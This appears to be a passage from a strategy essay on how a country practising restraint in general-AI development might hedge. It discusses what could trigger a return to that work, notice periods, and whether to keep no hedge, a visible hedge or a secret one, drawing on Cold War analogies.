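The country could also publish the conditions under which it would return to pursuing general AI. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country might have to build an atomic bomb if anyone attacked it, and said that the decision "depends least of all on Yugoslavia". A country that makes such a threat is also promising not to build the bomb if others leave it alone.

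Several triggers are possible for AI:

- A date. Everyone can see when it arrives, but Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to end will spend the preceding months preparing to race.
- A rival's capability, such as the automation of AI research. This fits the reason for hedging, but the rival may keep its best models secret or claim to be just below the line.
- The failure of talks, as Lifland proposes. This leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever is president.
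- A solution to the control problem. An expert council could decide when this had happened, though governments might not accept its decision.

Finke also recommends that a country give four months' notice before leaving an agreement, because a country outside the agreement might build a large data centre in about that time. If the restrained country gave four months' notice and then began the 145-day run, its rival would have nearly nine months' warning, which would be reassuring if the rival were cautious but would help it if it were aggressive.

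The ability to resume work on general AI quickly is more useful if the rival has also agreed to stop. In the main example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cooperation can last until month 18.9 if a country that detects cheating can restart at once, but only until month 10.9 if restarting takes two months. Being able to restart quickly can therefore support an agreement by making cheating less attractive. Under one-sided restraint, the rival has no agreement to break, so this ability deters it only if the restrained actor has published what would trigger a restart and the rival wants to avoid setting it off.

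### No hedge, a visible hedge or a secret one

A country could give up its general AI capacity completely, keep part of it under inspection, or hide what it keeps. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Design | Cost if the rival reaches general AI | Credibility | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge: sell surplus chips, delete models, disband teams | Highest | High, though nobody can prove the deletion | The rival exploits a country that can't respond |
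| Visible hedge: declared chips, sealed models, a small testing team | Lower if the country can return in time | Moderate, and dependent on inspection | A crisis sets off a race to restart |
| Secret hedge: hidden models, staff or chips | Potentially lowest | High until someone finds out, then very low | The rival races or attacks because it suspects more than exists |

A country that makes no preparations to build general AI quickly gives its rival the most time to be careful. This is worthwhile only if the rival uses that time well, because otherwise the country will lack its best means of responding.

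A secret hedge is hard to justify. It can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it, and if the rival suspects it exists, the rival has no reason to slow down. Secrecy removes the assurance that restraint needs, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Hidden teams would also have fewer outside experts to check their safety work. The main argument for secrecy is that the rival can't sabotage something it can't find. This applies mostly to models and staff, because 100,000 chips need a large building and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide.

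A visible hedge is the better choice for a country that thinks its rival might respond to restraint but isn't sure. The testing team would be the most valuable part of the hedge. By studying open-weight models under supervision, the team could judge how far the rival had got and keep the skills needed to return to building general AI less recklessly. A strict narrow-only law would have to exempt this work, and the rival would want to know how many people the team employed and how many chips it could use.

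Schelling described a disagreement among Cold War strategists over whether a government's preparations in a crisis should be invisible, so that they don't alarm the enemy, or so visible that the enemy can see when nothing is happening. A country with sealed chips would do better to make its preparations visible, because its rival could watch the seals during a crisis and, as long as they stayed intact, know that it still had at least the length of a training run to respond.
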